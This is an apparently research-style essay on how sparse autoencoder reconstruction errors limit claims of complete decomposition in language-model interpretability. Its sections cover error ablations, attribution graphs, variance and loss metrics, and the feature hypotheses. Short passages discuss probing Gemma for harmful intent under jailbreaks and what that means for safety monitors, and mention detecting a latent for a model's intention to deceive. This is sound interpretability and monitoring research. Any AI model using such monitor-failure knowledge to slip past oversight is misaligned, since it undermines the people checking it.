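In 2025, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, repeated the removal test on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope SAEs and also found that removing residual errors did far more damage than removing MLP and attention errors. To investigate what the residual errors were doing, the team then used sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls" and not with the nearer noun.

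The team calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt, which made the scores unstable, and some fell far outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the full model scores the right verb 0.6 higher than the wrong one and the empty circuit scores it 0.5 higher, a circuit that scores it 1 higher has a faithfulness of 5. Dividing averages over the whole dataset, as in Marks and colleagues' formula, would avoid most of this problem. The team instead kept only the prompts where the model scored the right verb more than 4 higher, which left 16,433 of 50,538. On these, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

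In an agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues had published for the same model, the error at layer 17 strongly affects a layer 18 latent for plural subjects. After layer 18, the errors matter much less. The team guessed that the errors contain unfinished steps in the computation of the later latents.

To test this, it ablated the residual errors at the sentence's last token in every layer except the last two, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. With the errors still ablated, it restored some of the later latents to their values in the unaltered model, choosing those with the highest attribution scores at each layer.

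| Latents restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The plural-subject latent in layer 18 | no improvement |
| 25 in layer 18 | about 0.6 |
| 25 in each of layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 3 in each of layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

Restoring latents in layers 16 and 17 alone had little effect. The result was similar when the team also ablated the errors at the word "that" and restored attention and MLP latents as well as residual ones.

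The full recovery depends on leaving the errors in the last two layers in place. When the team also ablated the error in layer 24, the restored latents helped less unless they included those in layer 21, and no set of restored latents made up for ablating the error in layer 25. Leaving more errors in place didn't always help. With 25 latents restored per layer, faithfulness was generally lower when the ablation stopped at layer 18 or 19 than when it continued to layer 23. The errors left in place came from activations that the earlier ablations had damaged, so they may have carried some of that damage forward.

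The team also tried setting the errors to zero, so the model ran on the SAE's reconstructions alone. Mean ablation instead adds the average error to each reconstruction. The choice can matter a great deal. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that if part of a model always produces the same non-zero value on a task, zeroing it can ruin the faithfulness score, while substituting its value from another input does no harm.

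When no latents were restored, zeroing the errors over a few layers did more damage than replacing them with their average (mean ablation). The team took this as rough evidence that the errors contain information common to all the prompts, which the average would preserve. With latents restored, zeroing gave higher faithfulness than mean ablation when the restored layers extended to layer 18 or beyond, and restoring 100 latents in each of layers 16 to 19 was enough to reach a faithfulness of 1. This surprised the team, which had expected zeroing to push the activations further from their normal range. One possible reason is that the average error is a poor fit for activations whose latents have been restored, but the experiment doesn't test this.

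To find the layers where the errors mattered most, the team ablated the errors in four layers at a time and restored nothing. The errors in layers 14 to 17 mattered most, and ablating those in any four layers from 18 onward had very little effect. Ablating the errors in eight layers at once did much more damage, and faithfulness was only about 0.3 when those were layers 11 to 18.

Ablating the errors over a longer stretch of layers does more damage, which suggests that layers throughout the stretch read from the error, or that distortions from successive reconstructions add up. If one layer wrote a feature that no SAE captured, ablating the error at any later layer would remove the feature from the residual stream at that token. Ablating the errors at earlier layers as well should then add little damage.

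For comparison, the team ablated latents in the same layers. In the early and middle layers, ablating latents did somewhat less harm than ablating the errors, and over eight layers it did much less, even where the latents had a higher total attribution score. But the team doubted that its groups of latents were a fair baseline. The team also didn't match the two ablations for size, and an error can be far larger than the contribution of ten latents.

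### Where the influence passes

Restoring a latent overrides whatever stopped the model from computing it. The recovery would therefore look the same whether the ablated errors contained the subject's number, other information needed to find the subject, or only corrections for the SAE's mistakes. Damaging layers 14 to 17 with random noise and then restoring the same latents would probably bring back the right verb too, but the team did not run this control.

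The way it chose the latents also makes recovery easier. It picked those with the highest estimated effect on the choice between the two verb forms, and faithfulness here measures only that choice. Setting a few of them to their normal values in layer 21 comes close to writing the answer into the residual stream.

The experiment shows that these latents can carry enough information to produce the right verb without most of the last token's errors. It doesn't rule out that the errors normally also influence the verb by another route, because restoring the latents could be enough either way.

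The damage may not be specific to agreement either. Li and Subramani found that ablating the attention heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit often hurt an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Ablating the residual error in 24 layers could likewise damage almost any task. Showing that the errors hold something specific to agreement would require measuring other tasks too.

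### What the errors might contain

The team favors cross-layer superposition as the explanation. Researchers at Anthropic had proposed that a model may build one feature over several layers, with each layer adding part of it. An SAE trained on only one layer may miss the feature unless it is nearly complete at that layer.

Suppose layers 16, 17 and 18 each add 1 to the strength of a plural-subject feature, and the SAEs activate a latent for it only above 2.5. The latent stays at zero in layers 16 and 17, so the error contains the feature at strength 1 and then 2. In layer 18 the strength reaches 3 and the latent activates. If an experimenter zeroes the errors in layers 16 and 17, the strength in layer 18 reaches only 1 and the latent stays off. Restoring the latent's activation repairs the damage.

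In this example, the errors contain sub-threshold activity that the model needs. One could look for this activity with the method from *Beyond a Bag of Features* by applying the layer 18 SAE to earlier layers and checking whether its plural-subject latents score just below their thresholds. But if the partial results pointed in different directions at different layers, the latents might not detect them.

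There is little direct evidence for cross-layer superposition. The Anthropic researchers trained a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents each describe several layers, and found that most latents were strongest at one layer and often faded gradually in the layers around it. They acknowledged that this could also happen if one layer wrote a feature and the next amplified it. The AI Safety Camp team tried to train its own crosscoder and check whether the error's importance rose and fell with particular latents, but abandoned the attempt because too many latents stopped activating.

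The errors could instead contain complete features that the SAEs never learned. The team found this unlikely because the important errors are linked through about 12 layers in a row, and it seemed odd that so many SAEs would miss something as common as subject number. But the SAEs share a training method and similar training text, so they could easily miss the same features. If a feature reduces squared distance too little to get a latent at one layer, the same may well be true at the next. The team also noted that the links between errors are weak evidence of a shared feature, because an error can contain many features and a single influential one is enough to produce a strong link.

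The errors might also contain a redundant mechanism for tracking subject number. Training might have left an older mechanism in the model after a better one developed, and the SAEs might have learned only the better one. If either mechanism were enough, removing the errors would do little damage, but it reduced faithfulness to 0.13, which the team considered too much damage for a side mechanism. Ablating the latents in late layers also destroyed performance, so the latents and errors seem to depend on each other.

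*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) offers a way to test such relations by combining two interventions: damaging a component in a normal run and repairing it in a damaged run. Together, they distinguish cases where a model needs both of two components, needs either one, or adds their separate effects. The restoration experiment repairs latents after damaging errors, so the reverse test would damage the latents and repair the errors. Even both tests might understate how much each component contributes, because other components can partly compensate for a missing one.

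Distortion in the reconstructions could also explain why the errors matter. A commenter on the team's post asked whether the linear or the nonlinear error caused the damage. If it was only the nonlinear error, the commenter suggested, that error might simply keep the activation within its normal range. If it was the linear error, the missing content might be a weak signal spread over several dimensions. Representing such a signal would take many latents but reduce the reconstruction error very little. The team replied that setting the error nodes to their values from the other sentence pushed the model towards the other verb form, as if the errors contained information about the particular sentence. The commenter agreed that this weakened the distortion explanation.

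It rules out a version in which the error is merely a constant that makes the activation look normal. But a distortion can contain information about the sentence too. Suppose the model represents a plural subject as 3 units along $(1, 0)$, and the SAE's latent has the slightly wrong direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. The best strength for this latent is 2.4, which gives

$$\hat{x} = (1.92,\ 1.44), \qquad \varepsilon = (1.08,\ -1.44).$$

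When the subject is singular, the activation and the error are both zero. A later neuron that takes the first coordinate as input gets 36 percent of its plural signal from the error. Moving the error from one sentence to the other would therefore change the verb, even though the dictionary's latent for plural subjects is active.

Testing the linear and nonlinear errors separately would help, but it would not settle the matter in the way the commenter suggested. Most weak activations of learned features belong to the nonlinear error, so damage from removing that error could still mean that the model needs those activations.

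### Probing the error

The team also considered whether the errors contain combinations of simpler features. It used statements such as "Bob: The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia", which have three properties: whether Alice is the speaker, whether the statement contains "not" and whether it is true. An exclusive or (XOR) of two properties is true when exactly one holds. The team trained linear classifiers, or probes, to detect the three properties and their three pairwise XORs in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B.

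The probes detected the XORs very well in both the error and the reconstruction, but better in the error. They also detected the basic properties better in the error than in the full activation, which is suspicious because the error is entirely determined by the activation. The training method seems to have caused this, because the optimiser was sensitive to vector length and the errors were about half as long as the activations. When the team switched to ordinary logistic regression on a wider set of properties, all the probes improved and those on the full activation did best.

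The error also had no advantage in two other tests. A truth probe trained on the error was worse at steering the model's answer than the alternatives. Probes trained on the error plus the six most relevant latents, a combination meant to exclude the irrelevant ones, were no better than probes trained on the full activation.

Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret, because an SAE is a nonlinear function and can create combinations itself. A latent that passes its threshold only when properties $A$ and $B$ both hold computes $A$ and $B$ together, and

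$$A \text{ XOR } B = A + B - 2\,(A \text{ and } B).$$

If the latent fires by mistake, the error contains the latent's output with a minus sign. A probe trained on the error might then find an XOR that the SAE produced and the language model never used.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Circuits built with newer methods still need error nodes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method, which uses transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. In the cross-layer version, a latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

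Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the output of a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. This is a fairly hard test, because they selected prompts where the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. The transcoder's normalised error was about 11.5 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for a transcoder with 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

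To study a single prompt, researchers add the reconstruction error back at every layer and hold the attention patterns fixed. The outputs then match the original model's exactly. The attribution graph shows how input tokens, latents and errors affect the latents and the output. No arrows lead into the error nodes, so the graph shows what an error affects but not what produced it.

They measure influence by taking the absolute value of every arrow's weight and scaling the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these weights, adding the strengths of all paths of every length gives

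$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Only input tokens and errors have no incoming arrows, so all influence on the output traces back to one or the other. The replacement score is the share that traces back to the tokens. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources other than errors, so partial explanations count toward it. Ameisen and colleagues report these scores alongside graphs for an example prompt.

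| Transcoder with 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement | Influence from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The two kinds of transcoder have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores, largely because influence passes through more steps in the per-layer graph. On another example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. If 20 percent of the input at each step came from errors, about $0.8^{2.3} \approx 60$ percent of the influence would trace back to the tokens in the cross-layer graph. With 22 percent from errors, the estimate for the per-layer graph is $0.78^{3.7} \approx 40$ percent. Both estimates are close to the reported scores. When paths are long, a modest error at each step can therefore prevent more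 than half of the influence from being traced back to the tokens.

The method counts positive and negative effects alike, so these percentages are not shares of the model's decision. It may also undercount what the errors contain. If 100 missing latents each had an effect of 0.1 on a node, with random signs, separate arrows would have a total weight of 10, but a single error node would combine them into a net effect of about 1 because opposite signs would mostly cancel.

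Deleting nodes from a graph to make it readable increases the part left unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, counting deleted nodes as errors. A less severe setting kept 236 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.87.

Adding the errors back also doesn't guarantee that the graph describes the original model's computation. The errors stay fixed when an experimenter changes a latent, whereas everything in the original model can respond. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects one layer later. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably over later layers.

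The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* applies this method to other models and keeps the error nodes. It creates nodes only for latents that are nonzero on the prompt, so weak activity that the transcoder has set to zero ends up in the error node with the rest of the transcoder's error. Users cannot separate the two using the graph.

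## What a claim of complete decomposition can rest on

Calling a decomposition complete can mean any of four things: (1) the latents explain nearly all the variance of the activations, (2) the language model predicts text about as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, (3) the model can still perform a particular task using the reconstructions, or (4) the dictionary contains a correctly labelled latent for every variable the model computes with. An SAE can meet any of the first three standards and fail the next one, and most papers report scores only for the first two.

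### Variance explained

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, and in many language models one direction accounts for most of the variance. Early MLP blocks write extremely large values, called massive activations, into a few entries of the residual stream at a few tokens, and later attention heads attend mostly to those tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

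Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The squared length of the error is the sum of its squared length along PC1 and its squared length in all the other directions. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where the two terms on the right use the same ratio, computed along PC1 and outside it. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, and the error along it was less than 0.3 percent of the total. Dropping the first term leaves

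$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

If the first principal component (PC1) holds 90 percent of the variance, the reported score understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of ten. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor was about 890. Its SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. An SAE that copied PC1 and returned the mean for everything else would have scored about 99.89 percent.

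Public SAEs have the same problem to very different degrees.

| Public SAEs | Median ratio of error outside PC1 to reported error |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| SAEs for Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope | 98.8 |

The ratio depends on preprocessing as well as on the dictionary. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it. With the same dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. For Qwen Scope, excluding the roughly 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths lowered the ratio to about 1.03. Engels and colleagues' figures for the scaling floor of the error come from Gemma Scope, so this correction would probably change them little.

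*Massive Activations* remedies the problem by subtracting the PC1 component from each activation, training the SAE on the remainder and adding the component back to the reconstruction. With 64 active latents per token, this lowered the unexplained variance outside PC1 by 33.9 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 0.8 to 4.9 percent in the other models tested. One reason for the gain is that an ordinary SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 at tokens with massive activations. But tokens without massive activations accounted for about 84 percent of the improvement in GPT-2, so the dictionary probably improved too. The improved SAE for Qwen still left about 22 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

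The language model uses PC1 to direct its attention, so it would be wrong to treat PC1 as a nuisance and count only the remaining variance. A percentage of variance explained always depends on how much weight each direction gets, and those weights may not match what the model uses.

### Prediction loss preserved

Squared error predicts the damage to a model's predictions fairly well within one family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, the rise in cross-entropy loss followed a power law in the squared error. The relation changed between designs, with TopK SAEs doing less damage than ReLU SAEs at the same squared error. It also depends on where in the model the SAE is applied, as seen in Marks and colleagues' figures for attention outputs and the residual stream.

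Measuring the loss directly avoids this problem, but the usual score, loss recovered, can hide severe damage. It equals

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Suppose the model has a loss of 2, the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 3, and replacing the activation with zeros raises it to 13. The score is $10/11$, or 91 percent. Yet the rise from 2 to 3 lowers the geometric mean probability of the true next token from 13.5 to 5 percent.

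The conversion into training compute that Gao and colleagues applied to GPT-4 gives a better idea of how severe the rise from 2 to 3 could be. If loss falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the training compute, a loss 1.5 times as high corresponds to

$$1.5^{1/0.05} = 1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300$$

times less compute. On this curve, the model with the SAE in place would predict text as well as one trained with 0.03 percent of the original compute.

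The answer depends heavily on the assumed curve. If training cannot remove the first unit of loss and the rest falls as $C^{-0.15}$, the same rise corresponds to about 100 times less compute. A reliable conversion needs a curve fitted to a family of similar models, which few researchers outside the large companies can train. Still, either curve gives a more sensible impression than the 91 percent figure.

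The conversion also shows why equal rises in loss can't be compared across models. On the first curve, a rise from 1.5 to 2 is equivalent to dividing compute by about 300, while a rise from 4.5 to 5 is equivalent to dividing it by about 8. A small rise in a strong model's loss may therefore reflect a large drop in capability.

Even the compute figure is only an analogy, because a damaged GPT-4 need not resemble a smaller model with the same loss. It may keep some rare skills and lose some common ones. Most text is also fairly easy to predict, so a strong model might lose much of its internal computation and still predict well on average.

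### Behaviour preserved

An SAE can badly damage a particular behaviour while barely changing the average loss on ordinary text. If a skill matters on one token in 10,000 and the SAE raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average rises by only 0.0005.

*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared loss and task performance in GPT-2 small. In the task, Lambada, the model must predict one particular word after a passage, and the unaltered model answered 26.6 percent of 1,000 examples correctly. Reconstructions at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same average loss on these passages, but the model answered fewer correctly with the SAE at layer 11. Sometimes the model switched to the right answer even though that answer had become less likely, apparently because the answers it had ranked higher lost even more probability.

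The same experiments show that SAEs that preserve the model's loss on short text may not preserve it on longer text. The SAEs were trained on passages of 128 tokens. On longer passages, they activated many more latents, reconstructed the activations poorly and harmed the model's performance much more, especially in the early layers.

Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) ran a stronger test of what an SAE loses. They trained probes to detect requests for harmful help in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, mostly at layer 20. They made the task harder with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards, and with harmless requests about harmful text, such as counting its words. They then tested the probes on different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, to see whether the probes had learned the concept itself.

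Ordinary linear probes on the full activation performed almost perfectly, even on the new datasets. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new datasets. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

These comparisons partly reflect the small number of latents, so Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the whole reconstruction, with as many inputs as the ordinary probes. These probes also did significantly worse on the new datasets, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the SAEs discard information relevant to harmful intent.

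That result is direct evidence about the reconstruction error, but it doesn't identify which source of error is responsible. The probe also doesn't show that Gemma uses the information. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and that the probe may combine many other concepts. But the loss matters for a monitor that has to catch harmful requests, whichever explanation is right.

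The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs because their latents revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless datasets, which the researchers then removed. Without this cleaning, the ordinary probes might have relied on the formatting and generalised less well.

### Predicting what combinations of latents do

Explaining or controlling a behaviour usually requires knowing what several latents do together. An SAE's reconstruction sums the contributions of its latents, but the layers after it are nonlinear, so the combined effect of several latents on behaviour may differ from the sum of their separate effects.

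Suppose a model answers correctly, scoring 1, if at least one of two latents is active, and scores 0 otherwise. The best prediction that adds a separate effect for each latent is 0.25 with neither active, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. This leaves a third of the variance in the score unexplained, even though we know exactly what each latent does alone.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this unexplained share in Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed 384 random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They estimated each latent's separate effect from 256 of the subsets, then used those estimates to predict the model's response to removing the other 128.

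The separate effects never explained the response completely, though the unexplained share was often small. In all 18 comparisons, it was lower for the SAE's latents than for randomly rotated directions spanning the same space. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, for example, the median was 2 percent for the latents and 12 percent for the rotated directions. This is evidence in favour of SAEs, because any set of directions spanning that space would reconstruct the activation equally well.

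But better reconstruction did not go with more predictable effects. Across six SAEs for Gemma 3 1B and three tasks, Ma, Mei and Sala compared each prompt's reconstruction error with how often the additive prediction got the direction of a change in behaviour wrong. The rank correlations were between −0.11 and −0.01. The unexplained share correlated more strongly with this error rate, at 0.27 to 0.43, but some correlation is unsurprising because both measures assess how well separate effects predict the same responses.

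The experiment left the reconstruction error in place throughout, so it can't show what the omitted content does. But it adds a separate requirement, which is that a complete decomposition should also predict the effects of changing several latents at once. A decomposition could preserve the intact model's behaviour and still predict those effects poorly.

Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The gain was larger in a steering experiment, where the researchers added combinations of 16 published directions to Llama 3.1 8B while it answered exam questions. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the combinations rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Sixteen latents have 120 pairs, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million, so a complete table of interactions is infeasible unless most of them are negligible.

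### Every causal variable named

Even perfect reconstruction wouldn't show that an SAE had found the model's own variables. Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives the example of a model that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A dictionary of these six directions could reconstruct the activations perfectly, but so could a dictionary of nine, with one for each combination such as "red triangle".

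Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so they preserve the variance, the loss and the model's behaviour. The nine-latent dictionary is also sparser, because a red triangle activates one latent instead of two. Yet it has no latent for red. If a later layer uses only the colour, a researcher would find three latents affecting that layer and might never identify the variable they share. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with a separate latent for every activation, which would reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active latent without explaining anything.

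Real dictionaries move in this direction as they grow. A latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry, and *A is for Absorption* shows that such splitting does not reliably produce a clean hierarchy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues give a further, theoretical reason for doubt in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They find that unless the true features are extremely sparse, standard SAEs generally fail to recover them from superposition, shrinking some and making others vanish.

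One might hope to identify the real variables by deleting latents and keeping those with the largest effects. The massive activations show how this can go wrong. Suppose PC1 lies along $(1,0)$ and the SAE has latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. With both at strength 10, they rebuild the activation $(12, 0)$ exactly:

$$10\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (12,\ 0).$$

Deleting the first latent leaves $(6, -8)$. The second latent's contribution no longer cancels, so the reconstruction now has −8 along an axis where the activation was zero. The first latent would look very important, although the model may have no variable in its direction.

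*Massive Activations* found that, of the 50 trained SAE latents in GPT-2 whose deletion raised the loss most, an average of 47 had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four models tested, removing only the part of each important latent outside PC1 caused 88 to 100 percent as much damage as removing the whole latent. Large effects can therefore come from how the SAE rebuilds an activation, roughly as expected under the substitution view.

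Excluding latents that overlap noticeably with PC1 removed only about 1 to 4 percent of the active dictionary, and between 77.5 and 96 percent of the new top 50 latents then had a match in another run. A latent that appears in only one run is a poor candidate for a variable of the model, but one that recurs is not necessarily a variable either, since separately trained SAEs could share the same error.

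### The strong and weak feature hypotheses

In an essay, Smith considers what would have to be true for a catalogue of latents to describe a model completely. The weak hypothesis is that some or many of the features a network uses correspond to directions in its activations, and the strong hypothesis is that all or nearly all do. A complete catalogue of labels also requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

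SAEs have produced much evidence for the weak hypothesis, but finding more directions doesn't establish the strong one, because a method that can only find directions can't detect anything else the model contains. The dense remainder in Engels and colleagues' account of the error would violate the strong hypothesis if the language model used it.

Smith's essay also gives reasons why some directions might be hard to label. A program may use a counter to track how many times it has repeated a step. The counter has a clear function, but it doesn't correspond to any property of the program's input or output. Someone who tried to label a similar variable in a language model by reading texts that activated it might find no pattern.

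More radically, some knowledge may have no variable of its own. Smith takes this idea, tacit representation, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because of a long search through possible continuations. It records the result of the search, but may not store the reason for the choice as a separate entry anywhere. A model could likewise pursue a goal through many small habits without containing a latent for it.

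AlphaZero is an imperfect comparison because its search runs outside the neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. But the example still shows that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't represent explicitly, which refutes the claim that every capability must have a feature. Experiments would need to measure how often language models do this.

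Such experiments are hard to design. A commenter on the essay pointed out that current methods can't distinguish a model that lacks a complete set of features from one whose features people can't understand. Smith replied that a structure that had a clear function but didn't fit the one-direction model would count against the strong hypothesis, and he cited work on features that need more than one dimension. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident and said the strong hypothesis was wrong.

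Neither hypothesis settles whether a model uses its weak activations. Under the strong hypothesis, a feature may still be active but too weak to pass an SAE's threshold, so the catalogue could list every feature while the sparse code omitted some active ones on each token. Under the weak hypothesis, restoring all the weak latents might still leave out computations that no latent describes.

### What a partial decomposition is good for

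The best defence of SAEs is that they can be useful without being complete. Smith and colleagues argue that an approximate account of a model may be enough to investigate a strange failure or learn how it represents a goal internally. As a modest example, they used latents to find formatting problems in a dataset. They still gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, mainly because they and others had found few tasks where SAEs clearly beat simpler methods.

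This defence is convincing for claims that something exists. If researchers find a latent that tracks a model's intention to deceive, and changing the latent changes the deception as expected, a large error elsewhere doesn't invalidate the finding. Smith's essay makes the same distinction between existence proofs and exhaustive guarantees.

A claim that something is absent needs much more evidence. In the earlier interference example, 60 features of strength 10 were active on a token, so each accounted for about 1.7 percent of the activation's squared length. An SAE could explain 98 percent of that activation and still miss one of its strong features. To rule out a dangerous feature by checking every label, a researcher would need to bound what the SAE's error could contain and how much that error could affect the model.

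Reporting the error makes a partial decomposition more useful because readers can see which conclusions it supports. A total percentage isn't enough to show this, so a good report would also give the error outside the first principal component (PC1), the effect of substituting the reconstruction on the relevant task, and the loss in absolute terms. If the decomposition is used to explain a circuit, the error nodes should stay visible in the circuit.

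### Dense side channels and other remedies

*Massive Activations* carries PC1 separately in a small dense side channel, with one coefficient per token bypassing the sparse code. The SAE then no longer has to represent a signal that was never sparse. Error in other directions also fell, which adding PC1 back would not have achieved by itself. In some models, damage to the language model fell by as much as 44 percent.

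The extra coefficient explains only part of the gain. When the SAE used one fewer latent to offset the coefficient, it kept 68 to 80 percent of the gain in three models and 99 percent in Qwen. In an image model, carrying PC1 separately lowered the error outside it from 0.343 to 0.333, while carrying a random direction gave 0.344, so the choice of direction mattered.

A wider channel could carry other dense signals, such as the position information that occupies about 20 dimensions in GPT-2 small. But as the channel widens, a good score becomes weaker evidence of a complete decomposition, because a channel with as many dimensions as the activation would reproduce it perfectly without showing what any part of it represents. Researchers should therefore count the channel's content as unexplained until someone describes what it does.

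Another limitation of choosing the channel by variance is that weak activations would be among the last things it captured, because by definition they vary little in any direction. The channel may still help capture them indirectly by freeing latents that can then pass the threshold.

Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has similar variance, which gives small components more weight during training. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it lowered the error outside PC1 by 39.4 percent, slightly more than the 37.6 percent achieved by carrying PC1 separately with the same number of coefficients. But it made the total error 2.4 times as large. A researcher who chose SAEs by variance explained would therefore reject the whitened SAE, even though it captured more of the activity outside PC1. Whitening also amplifies any noise in the low-variance directions, and squared error doesn't measure whether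 the model uses the additional activity captured.

Adding a small L1 penalty to a TopK SAE makes its latents more consistent between training runs. The two partly aligned latents in the earlier example need a total strength of 20 to reconstruct a component that one aligned latent could represent with a strength of 12, so the penalty is smaller for the single latent. In GPT-2, adding the penalty raised the share of important latents that recurred in another run from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1 percent. The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, but it can also prevent arbitrary decompositions, at least when it is this small.

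Training an SAE on the language model's predictions addresses the second claim, because it could in principle make the SAE keep a weak activation that affects the output and discard a strong one that does not. Results so far are mixed. Olmo and colleagues got only a small improvement by ranking latents with the gradient of the loss, and the end-to-end SAEs that Lee and Heimersheim tested preserved predictions but moved activations far from their original values.

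Training an SAE to produce the right output also weakens the loss as evidence. The SAE can learn to produce that output by a different computation from the model's, so a low loss no longer suggests that it has kept the model's intermediate variables. Researchers would have to check the reconstruction at later layers, on tasks outside the training data, and under interventions on single latents and combinations of latents. An SAE that passed the first two checks but responded differently to interventions would have copied the model's behaviour without explaining it.

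None of these methods tests whether the labels are right. Gao and colleagues tried an approach that does. They predicted each latent's activation from its explanation alone, put the predicted values through the decoder and measured the language model's loss with the result. Before decoding, they rescaled each prediction $s$ of the true activation $a$ by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

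which minimises its average squared error. The test penalises an explanation that misses weak activations as well as one that predicts activations that aren't there. It used simple word patterns in GPT-2, so a high loss could reflect crude explanations instead of bad latents. With better explanations, it would give a direct measure of how much of the model's predictive ability survives when researchers keep only what they can put into words.
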